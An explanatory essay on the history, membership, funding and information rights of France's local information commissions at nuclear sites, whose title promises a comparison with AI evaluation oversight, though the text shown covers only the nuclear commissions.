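# France's local information commissions at nuclear sites, and what such a body could add to oversight of AI evaluation

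## How French nuclear safety is organised and where the commissions came from

A *commission locale d'information* (CLI), or local information commission, is a body of local elected officials, environmental associations, trade unions and other local representatives that monitors the safety of a French nuclear site. Every major site has one. A commission can question the company that runs the site and the safety authority, and it can order its own studies, but it makes no decisions about safety. The first dates from 1977, when a council in Alsace wanted to respond to protests against a new power station. The commissions had no basis in statute for almost thirty years afterwards.

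### Who does what

Responsibility for safety starts with the operator, the company or institute that runs an installation. EDF runs the power stations, Orano most of the fuel-cycle plants, the research institute CEA its laboratories, and Andra the waste repositories. *Ma CLI*, a guide for new members from ANCCLI, the commissions' national federation, describes the operator as the "first responsible" for its installations. In practice, an inspector who finds a fault tells the operator to correct it, and the operator remains responsible for keeping the plant safe.

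The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which is independent of the government, inspects France's nuclear sites. Five full-time commissioners head it for non-renewable six-year terms. The President of the Republic appoints three, and the presidents of the two chambers of Parliament appoint one each. ASNR also writes technical rules and grants most authorisations, according to *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. It had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025, of whom 367 held at least one inspector's qualification.

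A separate sanctions commission of four senior judges imposes fines, but only in cases that the five commissioners refer to it. This separation is meant to prevent the same people from investigating, accusing and judging. The government created the sanctions commission by ordinance in February 2016, but its members took office only in October 2021.

Two of ASNR's routines matter a good deal to the local commissions. After an inspection, ASNR sends the operator a follow-up letter (*lettre de suite*) listing what the inspectors found and what the operator must correct. It publishes these letters, so local residents can read them. The second routine is the periodic safety review, in which the operator re-examines the safety of each installation every ten years. The installation's continued operation depends on the outcome. For EDF's 900-megawatt reactors, the fourth review covers operation beyond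 40 years, according to the list of public guides in ASNR's *L'information et l'association des publics*. Of the country's 57 reactors, 39 have now run for more than 40 years, according to *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint statement by ASNR, the commissions' federation and the national transparency committee.

The most important decisions remain with ministers. Creating a nuclear installation requires the government's authorisation and dismantling one requires a decree. In both cases, the minister for nuclear safety acts after hearing ASNR's opinion. The minister can also suspend an installation that presents serious risks, again after hearing ASNR's opinion. The government also writes the general regulations.

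The prefect, the state's representative in each *département* (one of about a hundred French districts, each with an elected council), is responsible for protecting the population in an emergency and prepares an off-site emergency plan, the *plan particulier d'intervention*. The zone this plan covers around power stations has grown from a radius of 10 kilometres to 20. During an accident, ASNR supervises the operator's efforts to make the plant safe and advises the government on measures for the public, but it does not run the evacuation.

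ASNR took over at the start of 2025 from two bodies. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) regulated, inspected and made decisions, and the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), a public institute, supplied ASN with technical analysis. For most of their history, the commissions dealt with these two bodies rather than with ASNR.

### Fessenheim, 1977

The CEA had exclusive charge of French nuclear affairs from its creation in 1945, and it explained little of its work to the public. Its own former employees hardly dispute this. GAENA, a group of CEA retirees that writes pro-nuclear briefing papers, gave its *Sécurité nucléaire* (2025) a subtitle that translates as "from non-communication to transparency".

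The first commission grew out of local opposition to the nuclear power station at Fessenheim, on the Rhine in Alsace. As the first reactor neared start-up, opponents held a 24-day protest fast, thousands of people marched in Strasbourg and Colmar, and 64 Alsatian municipalities adopted anti-nuclear resolutions, according to a later account by the site's commission, the CLIS de Fessenheim. The council of the Haut-Rhin *département* responded on 6 May 1977 by setting up a commission to monitor the plant.

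The commission had twenty members: ten *département* councillors, five mayors from the thirteen communes near the station, and five representatives of nature-protection associations. It was meant to help give the population objective information, work out procedures for an accident, and gather information relevant to people's safety. The Conseil Général du Haut-Rhin's *Commission Locale d'Information (CLI) du Centre Nucléaire de Production d'Electricité (CNPE)* (2008), a report to the council's members, presents it as the first such body at a French nuclear installation. No law provided for it. Elected officials held fifteen of the twenty seats and the unions had none, so the people who had marched got, at best, a minority of the seats in a body that the council controlled.

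In the council's report, the 1977 body is a *commission de contrôle*; in the commission's own account, it is a *commission de surveillance*. Both names suggest a body that checks on somebody. When the national government took up the idea four years later, it chose the name *commission d'information* instead.

### The Mauroy circular and its limits

Pierre Mauroy, prime minister of the left-wing government that took office in 1981, signed the founding text on 15 December of that year. (The Haut-Rhin report gives the 19th, but the document itself is dated the 15th.) *Commission d'information auprès des grands équipements énergétiques* (Gouvernement français, 1981) opens with the National Assembly's debate on the energy plan and the need to share responsibility between the state, the regions and local councils. It was part of the decentralisation programme of the time, not a response to an accident.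 It allowed commissions at large coal- and oil-fired power stations, big hydroelectric works and underground gas stores as well as nuclear sites, but Mauroy particularly wanted one soon at every civil nuclear site.

A circular is an instruction from the government to its own officials, so it gives citizens no rights they could enforce in court against an operator. This one also made the commissions voluntary. They need "not be imposed", and the initiative lay with the council of the *département*. Mauroy still offered the commissions quite a lot. They could have the operators' information and studies, and the requirements that the supervising administrations had imposed on the operators, except for industrial and commercial secrets, defence secrets and anything that might help a saboteur. He promised that the government would apply these exceptions only where strictly necessary. A commission's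 president could send the energy minister any opinion or recommendation. Unions, farmers, industry and approved environmental associations could join, while elected officials kept at least half the seats.

Mauroy also wanted commissions in place before the decision to build, so that local people could follow the choice of a site from the start. He provided for a national conference of the commissions' presidents, which the energy minister would convene at least once a year.

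Jean-Claude Delalonde, president of the commissions' federation, later told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale that few had applied the circular at the time. Mauroy had also asked for the commissions' presidents to hold a conference every year, but they did not hold their seventh until February 1995, more than thirteen years later.

By then Chernobyl had changed what people expected. Delalonde (2020), in *Comment développer la transparence et la participation dans le domaine du nucléaire*, traces French distrust of the industry to the 1986 accident, when recognised experts fought in public and everybody else lacked information. He also notes that a law of July 1978 had already created a right of access to documents held by public authorities, so the lack of information after Chernobyl was at least partly a problem of practice rather than law. A contributor to the institutional history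 that ASN published calls the accident the catalyst for two associations, CRIIRAD and ACRO, which measure radioactivity independently of the state and the industry. They gave citizens another source of measurements when they did not believe the official ones. The local commissions, whose meetings included operators and officials, had to show they could be useful in some other way.

Thirteen years after the circular, nobody had settled whether the commissions should watch the plants or pass on information about them. For the 1995 conference, the safety authority, then a directorate answering to ministers, devoted an issue of its review to the commissions. In the preface to ASN's *Les commissions locales d'information* (1995), the directorate's head, André-Claude Lacoste, listed questions that were still open. He asked whether the commissions should have a surveillance role, take part in public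 inquiries and emergency preparations, or order expert studies separate from the official ones, and who should sit on them. He reported agreement on some improvements and "a real debate" on many of the rest.

In 2000 the commissions founded a national federation, the Association nationale des comités et commissions locales d'information (ANCCLI). The conference of presidents had met only when a minister called it, but ANCCLI was the commissions' own organisation. It could speak to national bodies between conferences and support small commissions that had little staff or technical knowledge.

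### A basis in law

Parliament gave the commissions legal standing on 13 June 2006, twenty years after Chernobyl, through the law on transparency and security in nuclear matters (*loi TSN*). The law made a commission compulsory at every *installation nucléaire de base*, the legal category that covers reactors, fuel plants, large research facilities and waste repositories. It also recognised the federation and turned the safety authority into an independent body, ASN. Finally, it gave any person the right to obtain from operators the information they hold on radiation risks and their measures against them, whereas the 1978 law had dealt with public authorities.

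The same law created the Haut Comité pour la transparence et l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire (HCTISN), the High Committee. ANCCLI, also a national body concerned with transparency, represents the local commissions, whereas HCTISN brings them together with operators, unions, associations, members of Parliament, experts and government departments. Like the commissions, HCTISN has an advisory role and no power to make decisions. It meets in full session four times a year, can take up any question about access to nuclear safety information, and publishes its opinions. Its subjects have included the faults in the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3, EDF's new reactor in Normandy, and the cracking that EDF detected in pipes at several other reactors.

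*Décret no 2008-251 du 12 mars 2008 relatif aux commissions locales d'information* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) then set the working rules. The president of the *département* council creates the commission after consulting the prefect, the safety authority and the communes concerned. The commission must meet in full at least twice a year, and a quarter of its members can force a meeting if none has taken place for two months. It publishes a report each year. By majority vote, it can formally refer a matter to the safety authority or to ministers. The commission, or its bureau if it has delegated the choice, approves any expert study, and the public must have access to the results. Operators and state officials attend, receive the same documents as the members and may speak, but cannot vote.

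This answered several of Lacoste's questions of 1995. The commissions could order their own studies, and their membership rules no longer varied with each council's preferences. The decree also set ANCCLI's purpose, which is to represent the commissions before French and European authorities and to help them with common problems. Every commission sends the same number of delegates to ANCCLI's general assembly, whatever the size of its site.

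At Fessenheim, the new system initially looked much like the old one. The decree required new commissions by 1 January 2009, and in December 2008 the Haut-Rhin council considered a proposal to transfer the ten councillors on the existing commission to its successor. However, the council could no longer choose to go without a commission.

### From 2015 to the merger

The energy transition law of 17 August 2015 was a general energy statute with one part on nuclear safety and informing citizens. Its most visible effect on the commissions was to require them to hold at least one public meeting a year. Until then, a commission could do most of its work among its own members and publish an annual report. The Fukushima accident had happened in 2011. In their joint statement of 2026, ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI say the accident confirmed the need for fast, intelligible information in a crisis, though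 they do not name it as the cause of the 2015 law.

A decree of 14 March 2019 then gathered the scattered rules on nuclear installations and transparency into the environment code. It mostly reorganised existing rules, but it placed those on the commissions in the same code as those on the authority and the operators. It also left some details of the 2008 decree out of date, including the share of seats reserved for elected officials.

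The latest change was the merger of ASN with nearly all of IRSN on 1 January 2025, under the law of 21 May 2024, whose full title presents the reorganisation as a response to the revival of the nuclear industry. The commissions had not asked for the merger, and while the bill was before Parliament their federation, ANCCLI (2024), called it hasty at a time that needed stability and trust. ANCCLI argued that nuclear power had regained public confidence thanks in part to twenty years of robust organisation and openness, and that nobody could yet measure the effects of reorganising the system. The commissions had a particular interest because IRSN had opened its technical work to them. Relations have since been civil. In ASNR's published record of the commissions' 37th national conference, held after the merger, a speaker on their side mentions both "legitimate" questions about it and a climate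 of trust. A conference speech with the authority's president in the audience is weak evidence of how the commissions feel, but it shows that ANCCLI was still in dialogue with the authority.

ANCCLI marked the law's twentieth anniversary in June 2026 by publishing a history of nuclear transparency in France from 1945 to 2026. According to the joint statement, the history's conclusion is that transparency is never permanently secured, and that it requires solid institutions, experts from more than one side, real access to information and a permanent opportunity to challenge claims. The commissions' own history supports this fairly well. The first was created because of protest and a sympathetic government encouraged others, but the idea spread slowly until Parliament made the commissions compulsory.

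### What a commission may do today

There were 35 commissions in June 2026. A commission may question the operator and ASNR, ask to visit the site, take environmental samples around it, order independent studies and examine incidents. It may give opinions in public inquiries and when the prefect revises the off-site emergency plan. ASNR also invites commission representatives to accompany inspections. By majority vote, a commission can formally raise a concern with ASNR or the ministers. It cannot authorise or close an installation, order a repair, or fine an operator who ignores its advice.

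## Who sits on a commission, how it works and who pays

A commission acts by majority vote, so its membership matters. Article R. 125-57 of the environment code sets a minimum share for each group of members. These minimums come from the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019), which moved the rules on nuclear transparency into the code.

### The seats

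Elected officials hold at least 40% of the seats. They are members of Parliament, regional and *département* councillors, and councillors from the communes around the site. Environmental associations active in the *département* hold at least 10%, as do trade unions representing employees of the operator or its contractors. People with expertise in nuclear matters or communication, representatives of local business, and the official bodies of the medical professions together hold at least another 10%.

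These minimums add up to 70%, and the president of the *département* council decides who gets the other 30%. On a commission of 50, the rule guarantees 20 seats to elected officials and five to each of the other groups, which leaves 15. The president could lawfully give all 15 to elected officials, who would then have 35 seats, or to environmental associations, which would then have 20, as many as the elected officials. In a *département* on the border, at least three seats must go to people from the neighbouring country, which leaves 12 free. One must represent that country's territory, one must come from an environmental association, and one must have relevant expertise or come from local business.

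The commission for the Chinon power station, in the Loire valley, shows how a council may use this freedom. The Conseil départemental d'Indre-et-Loire's *La CLI de la Centrale Nucléaire de Production d'Electricité (CNPE) de Chinon* gives the membership below, based on orders that the council's president signed in 2017.

| Group | Minimum share | Minimum on a 50-seat commission | Chinon |
|---|---|---|---|
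| Elected officials | 40% | 20 | 40 |
| Environmental associations | 10% | 5 | 7 |
| Trade unions | 10% | 5 | 7 |
| Qualified people, business and medical representatives | 10% | 5 | 8 |
| Free seats | | 15 | |
| Total | | 50 | 62 |

Elected officials have nearly two-thirds of the votes at Chinon. The associations and the unions have seven seats each, the smallest number that meets the 2019 rule's 10% minimum on a commission of 62. Under that rule, the council could have given elected officials only one more seat.

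Chinon's commission has a higher share of elected officials than most. In 2017, the 35 commissions had nearly 3,000 members, or about 85 each, according to ASN's report for that year. About half of the members (1,500) were elected officials, which is roughly the share Mauroy asked for in 1981, although the law no longer requires it.

The commissions' federation, ANCCLI, instead gives eight board seats each to elected officials, trade unionists, people from associations, and experts or business representatives. In March 2024, MPs from the left-wing party La France insoumise proposed that the commissions themselves also have four groups with equal numbers of seats (Stambach-Terrenoir, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2024, *Amendement no CD275*). At Chinon, this would have reduced the number of elected officials from 40 to 15 or 16. The MPs withdrew the amendment in committee, but their party tabled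 a version of it again as the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 105 (Rect)*. A reasonable objection is that a mayor answers to every voter in the commune, while an association answers only to its members. But elected officials would still have had a quarter of the seats, and they could no longer have outvoted everyone else.

### In what sense the members are lay people

Ordinary residents have no category of their own, and the decree does not provide for choosing members by lot. A commission therefore brings together organised local interests rather than a sample of the local population. Someone who lives two kilometres from a reactor but belongs to no council, association or union can attend the public meeting or hope that the mayor raises their concerns.

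It is also only loosely a lay body. Most members have no professional training in nuclear safety, but a union representative may have worked inside the plant for twenty years, and the rules expressly allow nuclear specialists among the qualified members. Jean-Claude Delalonde, ANCCLI's president, told MPs under oath that some commissions had members who knew the subject perfectly and that others had none (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires*, 2018).

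Members who stay on a commission also gain technical knowledge. According to ANCCLI's *2024 Rapport d'activités* (2025), the federation offered them courses on radioactivity, reactor safety principles and emergency plans, along with seven half-day webinars on subjects such as falsified parts and small modular reactors. IRSN's experts joined members for an informal lunchtime video call on the third Thursday of each month. Any commission member could join standing groups on health, waste, dismantling, safety and the aftermath of accidents. The federation seems to want members to become more than lay people, since its declared aim is to make them more and more seasoned in nuclear questions.

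Some members have served for a very long time. Delalonde joined the Gravelines commission, near Dunkirk, in 1998. By the time of the 2018 hearing he had led ANCCLI for fifteen years and had just won another six, and he was still its president in June 2026. Such experience helps when members deal with full-time engineers. But the people who speak for the public may also have spent more of their lives with the operator and the regulator than with neighbours who never think about the plant. In their joint statement of 2026, ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI named generational renewal among the challenges ahead.

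### Appointment and the chair

The president of the *département* council decides the commission's composition, appoints all its members and sets the length of their terms. The president either chairs the commission or picks another elected member to do so. The decree reserves the post for elected officials, so no association, union or independent expert can hold it. At Chinon the chair is Fabrice Boigard, a vice-president of the council.

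Regional, *département* and municipal councils select their own representatives, which limits the president's choice. But the decree names no body to nominate the associations or the qualified members, so in practice the president can choose between a combative association and a placid one. The president must also consult the prefect, the safety authority and the communes, though two months' silence legally counts as approval. Giving local politicians control over appointments at least limits the national government's influence. At defence nuclear sites, by contrast, the State itself appoints the members of about fifteen comparable committees, ASN reported in 2017.

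Terms last up to six years and are renewable. Members are unpaid but can claim travel expenses at the civil service rate. A member who loses the position that qualified them for the seat, such as a councillor who is voted out, leaves the commission, and a successor serves the rest of the term.

The decree's articles on the commissions do not require members to declare interests in nuclear businesses. The same decree requires most members of the national High Committee, HCTISN, to declare any such interests they have held over the previous five years, and the committee publishes the declarations. Declarations would add little for the commissions' union representatives, since everybody knows who employs them. They would be more useful for the qualified members and the business representatives, whose firms may well sell services to the plant.

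The operator and the officials who attend without a vote still speak at meetings. Gérard Chaumontet, then ANCCLI's vice-president, who had chaired two commissions in the Drôme, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that everybody listened when ASN's representatives spoke, the operators most of all. A member who contests a technical claim has to do so in front of the people who know most about it, which can be intimidating but also means they can answer at once.

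### Meetings, and who controls the agenda

The law requires only two full meetings a year, and the compulsory public meeting may count as one of them. A quarter of the members can force a meeting, and its agenda must include the questions they raised. If nine months have passed without a public meeting, a quarter of the members can also demand one, and it must take place within three months.

On a 50-seat commission, the quarter of members needed to obtain a discussion is 13. If the associations and the unions each hold the minimum of five seats, they need three of the qualified or business members to join them. At Chinon they have 14 seats and would need 16 signatures. So a minority can usually obtain a discussion if it finds two or three allies, even if no elected official agrees.

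The chair sets the agenda after consulting the bureau, a small steering group that the chair heads and that includes at least one member from each category. A quarter of the members can put a worrying incident on the agenda, but the members can vote to start a study or make a formal referral to the safety authority, ministers or HCTISN only if the chair proposes it. The commission may also delegate these decisions to the bureau. A commission with an energetic chair could do a lot under these rules, but the law requires only two meetings a year and an annual report.

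Practice varies widely. Delalonde told MPs in 2018 that Gravelines met up to twenty times a year, but that many other commissions could not organise themselves to meet more than once a year and most had no secretariat. This is odd, because the law requires two meetings a year and makes the council's own staff responsible for the secretariat. Perhaps he meant that nobody worked on the commission full time, or perhaps some councils were ignoring the rules. His complaint should be treated with some caution because he was asking Parliament for money at the time, although he made it under oath. ASN gave a milder account for 2017, reporting that most commissions had held the required yearly public meeting, which implies that some had not.

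### Staff and money

Unless it becomes an association, a commission has no money or staff of its own. The council's staff run it and draft its budget. The commission or its bureau approves the draft, and then the council votes on it. Chinon's commission has no separate budget and uses the council's staff and resources, mainly those of its environment department.

Only ten of the 35 commissions had a project officer in 2018, according to Delalonde, and three of those officers worked half time. The other commissions typically borrowed a council employee for four hours a week. That is perhaps enough to book a room, send out the papers and write the minutes, but it leaves no time to read a safety file or chase an operator for an overdue answer. At a joint workshop in December 2024, one thing the commissions along the Loire wanted to improve was their dealings with the *département* councils.

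Central government also contributes, through the safety authority. Delalonde told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that, towards the end of the third quarter, each commission sends the authority's regional delegate a budget for the following year, justifying its spending and listing what local councils will pay. The authority then accepts or refuses the request. Delalonde defended this arrangement on the grounds that somebody has to stop ten commissions from ordering the same study. But it also means the regulator decides how much money goes to people whose job includes questioning it. Delalonde did not allege that the authority had ever punished a commission for being difficult, but a chair might still hesitate to attack it when the budget request is due.

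The amounts are small, and MPs have complained about them for years. In December 2011, nine months after Fukushima, Gille cited ANCCLI's estimate in a written question to the environment minister (*énergie nucléaire*) that a commission needed €150,000 a year and had €20,000 on average. The State was then paying a little over €600,000 a year for 38 commissions and their federation. The minister replied in March 2012 that this would rise to €1 million. ASN was still giving about €1 million in 2017, and Delalonde put the figure at €960,000 soon afterwards.

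*Financement des commissions locales d'informations* (Laisney, 2025), another MP's question, gives the most recent figure for the budget of the 35 commissions and ANCCLI: €1.3 million a year, or 0.22% of the 2024 yield of the tax on nuclear installations. That implies the tax raised about €590 million. Laisney asked whether the government planned to pay more, and the Assembly's page for the question still showed no answer in early 2026.

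Laisney did not say whether his €1.3 million included money from local councils. Delalonde told the 2018 inquiry that local authorities gave the commissions about €2 million a year on top of the State's grant. If €1.3 million were the whole budget, local funding would have collapsed since then. It is more likely to be the State's share alone, since Laisney was asking for more state money. If so, the State's contribution per commission rose from about €16,000 in 2011 to €37,000 in 2025, before inflation and before ANCCLI takes its part. Adding €2 million from local councils, if they still pay that much, brings the average budget per commission to roughly €94,000. This is well short of €150,000, but much closer to it than the MPs' questions suggest.

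Budgets vary widely around the average, though. In 2018 some commissions had €5,000 a year, about the price of one cheap study, while Gravelines had €30,000. A few *départements* paid for much more. The Drôme financed measuring instruments and paid CRIIRAD, one of the independent laboratories founded after Chernobyl, to carry out analyses. What a commission can do depends largely on how much the local council cares, and residents can influence that only by voting in council elections.

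The figure of €150,000 looks more like a bargaining position than a costing. Delalonde said it covered a project officer working between quarter-time and half-time, a few analyses or a study, and the notional cost of premises lent by a town hall. Those items are sensible, but ANCCLI quoted the same round number in 2011, 2018 and 2025, despite considerable inflation. Delalonde also conceded that the commissions had a reputation for asking ASN for little and did not spend all the money available, and that the unspent part went to ANCCLI. His explanation was that a commission without staff cannot meet, plan its work or draw up a budget request, so the poorest ones never ask. If so, which is plausible, a larger national fund might not reach the commissions that need it most. Some councils may also not want their commission to do very much.

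The commissions now have far more people to inform. Delalonde calculated that the State was spending 83 cents a year on each resident within 10 kilometres of a nuclear site. When the emergency zone grows to 20 kilometres, the same money comes to 17 cents each. Chaumontet expected the number of people in the zone around the Bugey power station, near Lyon, to rise from 70,000 to 1.2 million.

At the same hearing, the MP Anthony Cellier described a thesis from the École des Mines in Paris which found that operators declared more incidents where the local commission had a larger budget. Cellier took this to mean that better-funded commissions put more pressure on operators to report, not that their plants had more incidents. If he is right, commissions have this effect without any power to impose sanctions. But councils may also give more money to commissions at sites that already worry people,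 and Cellier's summary does not show whether the larger budgets came before the higher number of declared incidents.

### The levy that nobody collects

Parliament anticipated the problem in 2006 by providing that a commission with its own legal personality could receive a share of the tax on nuclear installations, under what is now article L. 125-31 of the environment code. In the version ASN described, this share would match the commission's other funds. Operators pay the tax, so they would have financed local scrutiny of their own sites without controlling the amount.

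To qualify, a commission has to become an association. The council's president proposes the change, and an absolute majority of the members must approve it. An association can sign its own agreements with public funders, accept gifts, sell publications and present its accounts to the regional audit court. About ten commissions had this status in 2017.

The levy needed a further provision in a finance act, and the government did not propose one. When Gille asked about it in 2012, the minister blamed the measure's "complexity". ASN repeatedly suggested that the government apply the measure, and reported in 2017 that nothing had happened. The following year, twelve years after the vote, Delalonde told MPs that ministers still cited complexity as the reason. In December 2025, Laisney accused the government of failing to meet its obligations under the same article.

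The levy does not seem complicated. At 1% of the tax, it would have raised €5 million in 2011, about what 35 commissions would need at €150,000 each. A better objection is that it would have helped only the ten or so commissions that were already associations, which were probably among the better organised. The others would have had to become associations first, which requires a proposal from the council's president. Even so, the levy would have given some commissions an income that neither the council nor the safety authority could easily cut.

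### The charge of winning acceptance for nuclear power

Some opponents of nuclear power say the commissions have been co-opted. They argue that if members spend years explaining reactors to their neighbours, and the neighbours become calmer about them, the industry benefits at public expense. In their view, the commissions exist mainly to produce this effect, whatever their members intend.

The charge is credible because the unions represent people whose jobs depend on the site, and many of the elected officials come from places that depend on it for part of their income. In the Drôme, Chaumontet said, nuclear sites used to supply 20% of the revenue from the main local business tax. Delalonde called nuclear power a taboo subject for elected officials in the communes concerned, who worry about jobs as soon as anybody mentions dismantling. An MP objected that most of these mayors sat on the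 commissions and took part in the discussions. Both accounts can be true, since a mayor can ask questions about a pipe and still not want to discuss closing the site.

Much of the members' training also comes from the bodies they are supposed to watch. ANCCLI relied on EDF, the waste agency Andra, the safety authority and the ministry to put on its webinars in 2024, although it also has its own scientific advisers. Members who learn how EDF's reactors work from EDF's engineers, the obvious people to explain them, may also adopt the engineers' view of which risks are worth discussing.

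ANCCLI's language sometimes supports the critics. During the debate on the merger, for example, it credited openness with restoring confidence in nuclear power. At the commissions' conference in December 2025, Yves Lheureux of ANCCLI described an evening of questions in a café near the Golfech power station, which he thought had demystified nuclear power a little and relieved some anxiety. Delalonde, opening the same conference, called nuclear power "our common good", according to ASNR's record. The joint statement of 2026 used the phrase more carefully, to describe safety and transparency. The difference matters because somebody who wants every reactor shut can still agree that safety is a common good.

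Even Stambach-Terrenoir and colleagues, whose party opposes nuclear power, have said that the commissions help to maintain citizens' confidence in the sector. They gave this as one reason for equal representation. They seem to have meant that confidence should rest on proper scrutiny, but an operator who wanted confidence without scrutiny could say the same about the commissions.

Delalonde replied in 2018 that ANCCLI is a *partie prenante sans parti pris*, a stakeholder that does not take sides. He described its members as divided equally among supporters of nuclear power, opponents, and people like himself who wanted to understand and insisted on safety. He said that all its positions since 2000 had been unanimous and concerned only safety and security, and that it was for governments to decide whether France should have nuclear power.

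Delalonde could point to friction with the authorities, which suggests that ANCCLI probably did not exist only to reassure people. In January 2017 it held a press conference to denounce what it saw as worsening safety governance. When ASN let reactors with suspect steam generators restart during a cold spell that winter, ANCCLI thought the decision rather hasty, and at its request ASN and IRSN met with members of the commissions to explain it. Delalonde had also told ASN that his federation would leave the steering committee for iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid after an accident, unless it received the overdue review of the last distribution.

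Unanimity is weaker evidence than he suggested, however. Supporters and opponents can easily agree that inspections should be thorough while leaving out the question that divides them, which is the one many opponents care about most. ANCCLI's 2024 position on Cigéo, Andra's project to bury the most dangerous radioactive waste deep underground at Bure, in eastern France, shows the difficulty. ANCCLI asked for a panel of international experts to follow the pilot phase and write an independent report, which Parliament could use when deciding whether to continue. In the same text, it wanted the pilot phase to end with a solid and shared guarantee that deep disposal was the right solution, although an independent panel might find that it was not.

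The anti-nuclear movement has not resolved whether to take part in the commissions. Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire", a federation of French anti-nuclear groups, has members on both sides. At the general assembly recorded by Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" (2018), one speaker was proud that the network included both people who fought daily inside the commissions and people who knocked down concrete walls at Bure. A year later, the programme of its *Congrès du Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire"* (2019) included a workshop on the network's relationship with institutions, and named the commissions and ASN among them. So the network as a whole was not boycotting the commissions, but its members evidently still disagreed about how to deal with them.

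If environmental associations that oppose nuclear power refused their seats, the council's president could offer those seats to associations that were happy with the plant. The decree reserves 10% of the places for environmental associations but doesn't require them to oppose nuclear power, and ANCCLI's board includes both kinds. The commission would keep meeting without the opponents, and nobody on it would collect the signatures needed to raise an awkward question.

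## The right to information from operators and the safety authority

Because a commission can't ask about a fault it has never heard of, the law obliges operators to tell the commissions some things without being asked, and it lets the commissions request other information. *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (Journal officiel, 2006) created most of these duties, which are now in articles L. 125-17 to L. 125-33 of the environment code. ASN's *Recueil de textes relatifs à la sûreté nucléaire* (2014) reproduces the codified wording. *Loi n° 2015-992 du 17 août 2015 relative à la transition énergétique* (Journal officiel, 2015) added site visits and notice of permanent shutdowns.

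The table combines these texts. INES is the international scale for rating nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Information or access | Must the commission ask? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a reportable incident or accident | No | "As soon as possible" |
| The operator's annual report | No | None for the commission's copy |
| Information requests that other people send to the operator | No | Eight days after the operator receives them |
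| The operator's replies to those requests | No | The same terms |
| Notice of a permanent shutdown | No | The operator must declare it two years ahead, or as soon as possible if it can justify shorter notice |
| Documents the commission needs for its work | Yes | None |
| A visit to see how the plant works | Yes, through the chair | None |
| A visit after an event at INES level 1 or above | Yes, through the chair | Once normal safety conditions return |

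### What the operator sends unasked

The incident notice is the most important item, but the law requires it only "as soon as possible", without a specific time limit, which could mean an hour or a week.

The duty to inform covers only events that the operator must declare to the authorities, and the operator is the first to judge which events those are. The Département de la Drôme's *Traitement des écarts, des événements et échelle INES* (2022), a presentation on how operators handle faults, quotes the ministerial order of February 2012, which requires the operator to examine every deviation from the requirements as quickly as it can. The operator decides how serious the deviation is, whether it counts as a "significant event", whether it breaks a rule and whether it needs immediate action. The operator must also review its deviations periodically to see whether many small ones add up to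 something larger.

So a commission hears about the events that the operator has classed as significant. The law doesn't oblige the operator to report smaller deviations to it or send it the review of their combined effect, although the commission could ask for both. Inspectors can fault an operator's classification, and a commission can read about this in the published follow-up letter, but perhaps only months later. Because operators have some room to decide what to declare, Anthony Cellier's reading of the École des Mines thesis is also more plausible.

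The annual report covers safety and radiation protection measures, reportable incidents, measured discharges into the environment, and the type and quantity of radioactive waste on the site. Before publication, the report goes to the plant's health and safety committee, which includes staff representatives, and the operator must attach any recommendations the committee makes. The report then goes to the commission and to HCTISN, the national High Committee.

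The information in the operator's annual report can be rather old by the time the commission receives it. The 2019 decree from the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire gives the operator six months after the end of the year to send the safety authority its copy. If the commission receives the report at the same time, it may learn about a discharge from early January almost eighteen months later. The report is useful for following trends in waste and discharges, but it can't replace an incident notice.

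The eight-day rule is more unusual. When a resident, journalist or association asks an operator for information on radiation risks, the operator must tell the commission about the request within eight days and also send it the reply. This gives the commission a running list of what other people want to know about the site, without any effort on its part. If several requests concerned the same piece of equipment, the chair could put it on the agenda for the next meeting.

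Operators are not required to send the commission their report on the periodic safety review, which is probably the most thorough examination a reactor gets in ten years. The 2006 law requires them to send it only to the authority and the ministers. The 2015 law partly made up for this by requiring a public inquiry into the operator's proposals before the authority can approve them, if the review takes place after a power reactor's 35th year of operation. The operator must also submit an interim report on the condition of important equipment five years after the review, but the law names only the authority as a recipient, so a commission that wants the interim report has to know that it exists and request it.

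The safety authority also sends the commissions much information voluntarily. ASN wrote in its report for 2017 that it regularly informed them about the files on their sites and always told them when it opened a public consultation. In the joint statement by ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI (June 2026), ASNR says it systematically publishes its decisions, opinions, follow-up letters and expert assessments. Commissions need no special right to read these public documents.

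### What a commission can demand

Article L. 125-24 contains the broadest right. The operator, the safety authority and other state services must give the commission all the documents and information "necessary" for its work. That work is also broad, since its legal task is to follow safety, radiation protection and the site's effects on people and the environment.

This gives a commission less of an advantage over an ordinary citizen than it seems to. The same article subjects the commission's requests to the general rules on access to information, including their exceptions. Members don't receive security clearance, and an operator may withhold from them whatever it may withhold from any citizen. Unlike a citizen, the commission can argue that it needs a document for its statutory work, but the operator can dispute that need. The text on HCTISN is slightly more favourable, because it lets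 HCTISN have any document that is "useful".

The right to information has broadened since 2006. It originally covered radiation risks and the measures against them, so an operator could have argued that a question about a chemical leak fell outside it. The 2015 law authorised the government to extend the right to everything the nuclear rules protect, which includes public health and nature generally. The government seems to have done so, since ASN's annual report for 2024 described operators' duty as covering the risks their activity poses to public health and the environment.

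The public's right covers information the operator already holds. A member of the public can use it to obtain an existing test result, but not to require EDF to carry out a new calculation for a scenario its engineers haven't thought of. The article on the commissions also refers to documents and information, and doesn't mention new work. The commission can pay for its own study if it has the money.

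A document sent to the commission doesn't necessarily reach all its members. Under the decree, each commission's internal rules determine how incoming information circulates, and a majority of the members in a full session must approve those rules. An association that wants to see every incident notice on the day it arrives should argue for this when the commission adopts its rules. Otherwise the notice may sit with the secretariat until the next meeting, which could be six months away.

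The commission can also hear from people who work at the plant. Representatives of the health and safety committee have the right to a hearing whenever they think it necessary, and the commission can also invite them. A hearing may be more useful than another document, because a maintenance worker can explain that a procedure takes twice as long as the time allowed for it, which an annual report is unlikely to mention. But the law provides for hearing representatives of the committee, not individual whistle-blowers, and the representatives may also worry about the future of the site.

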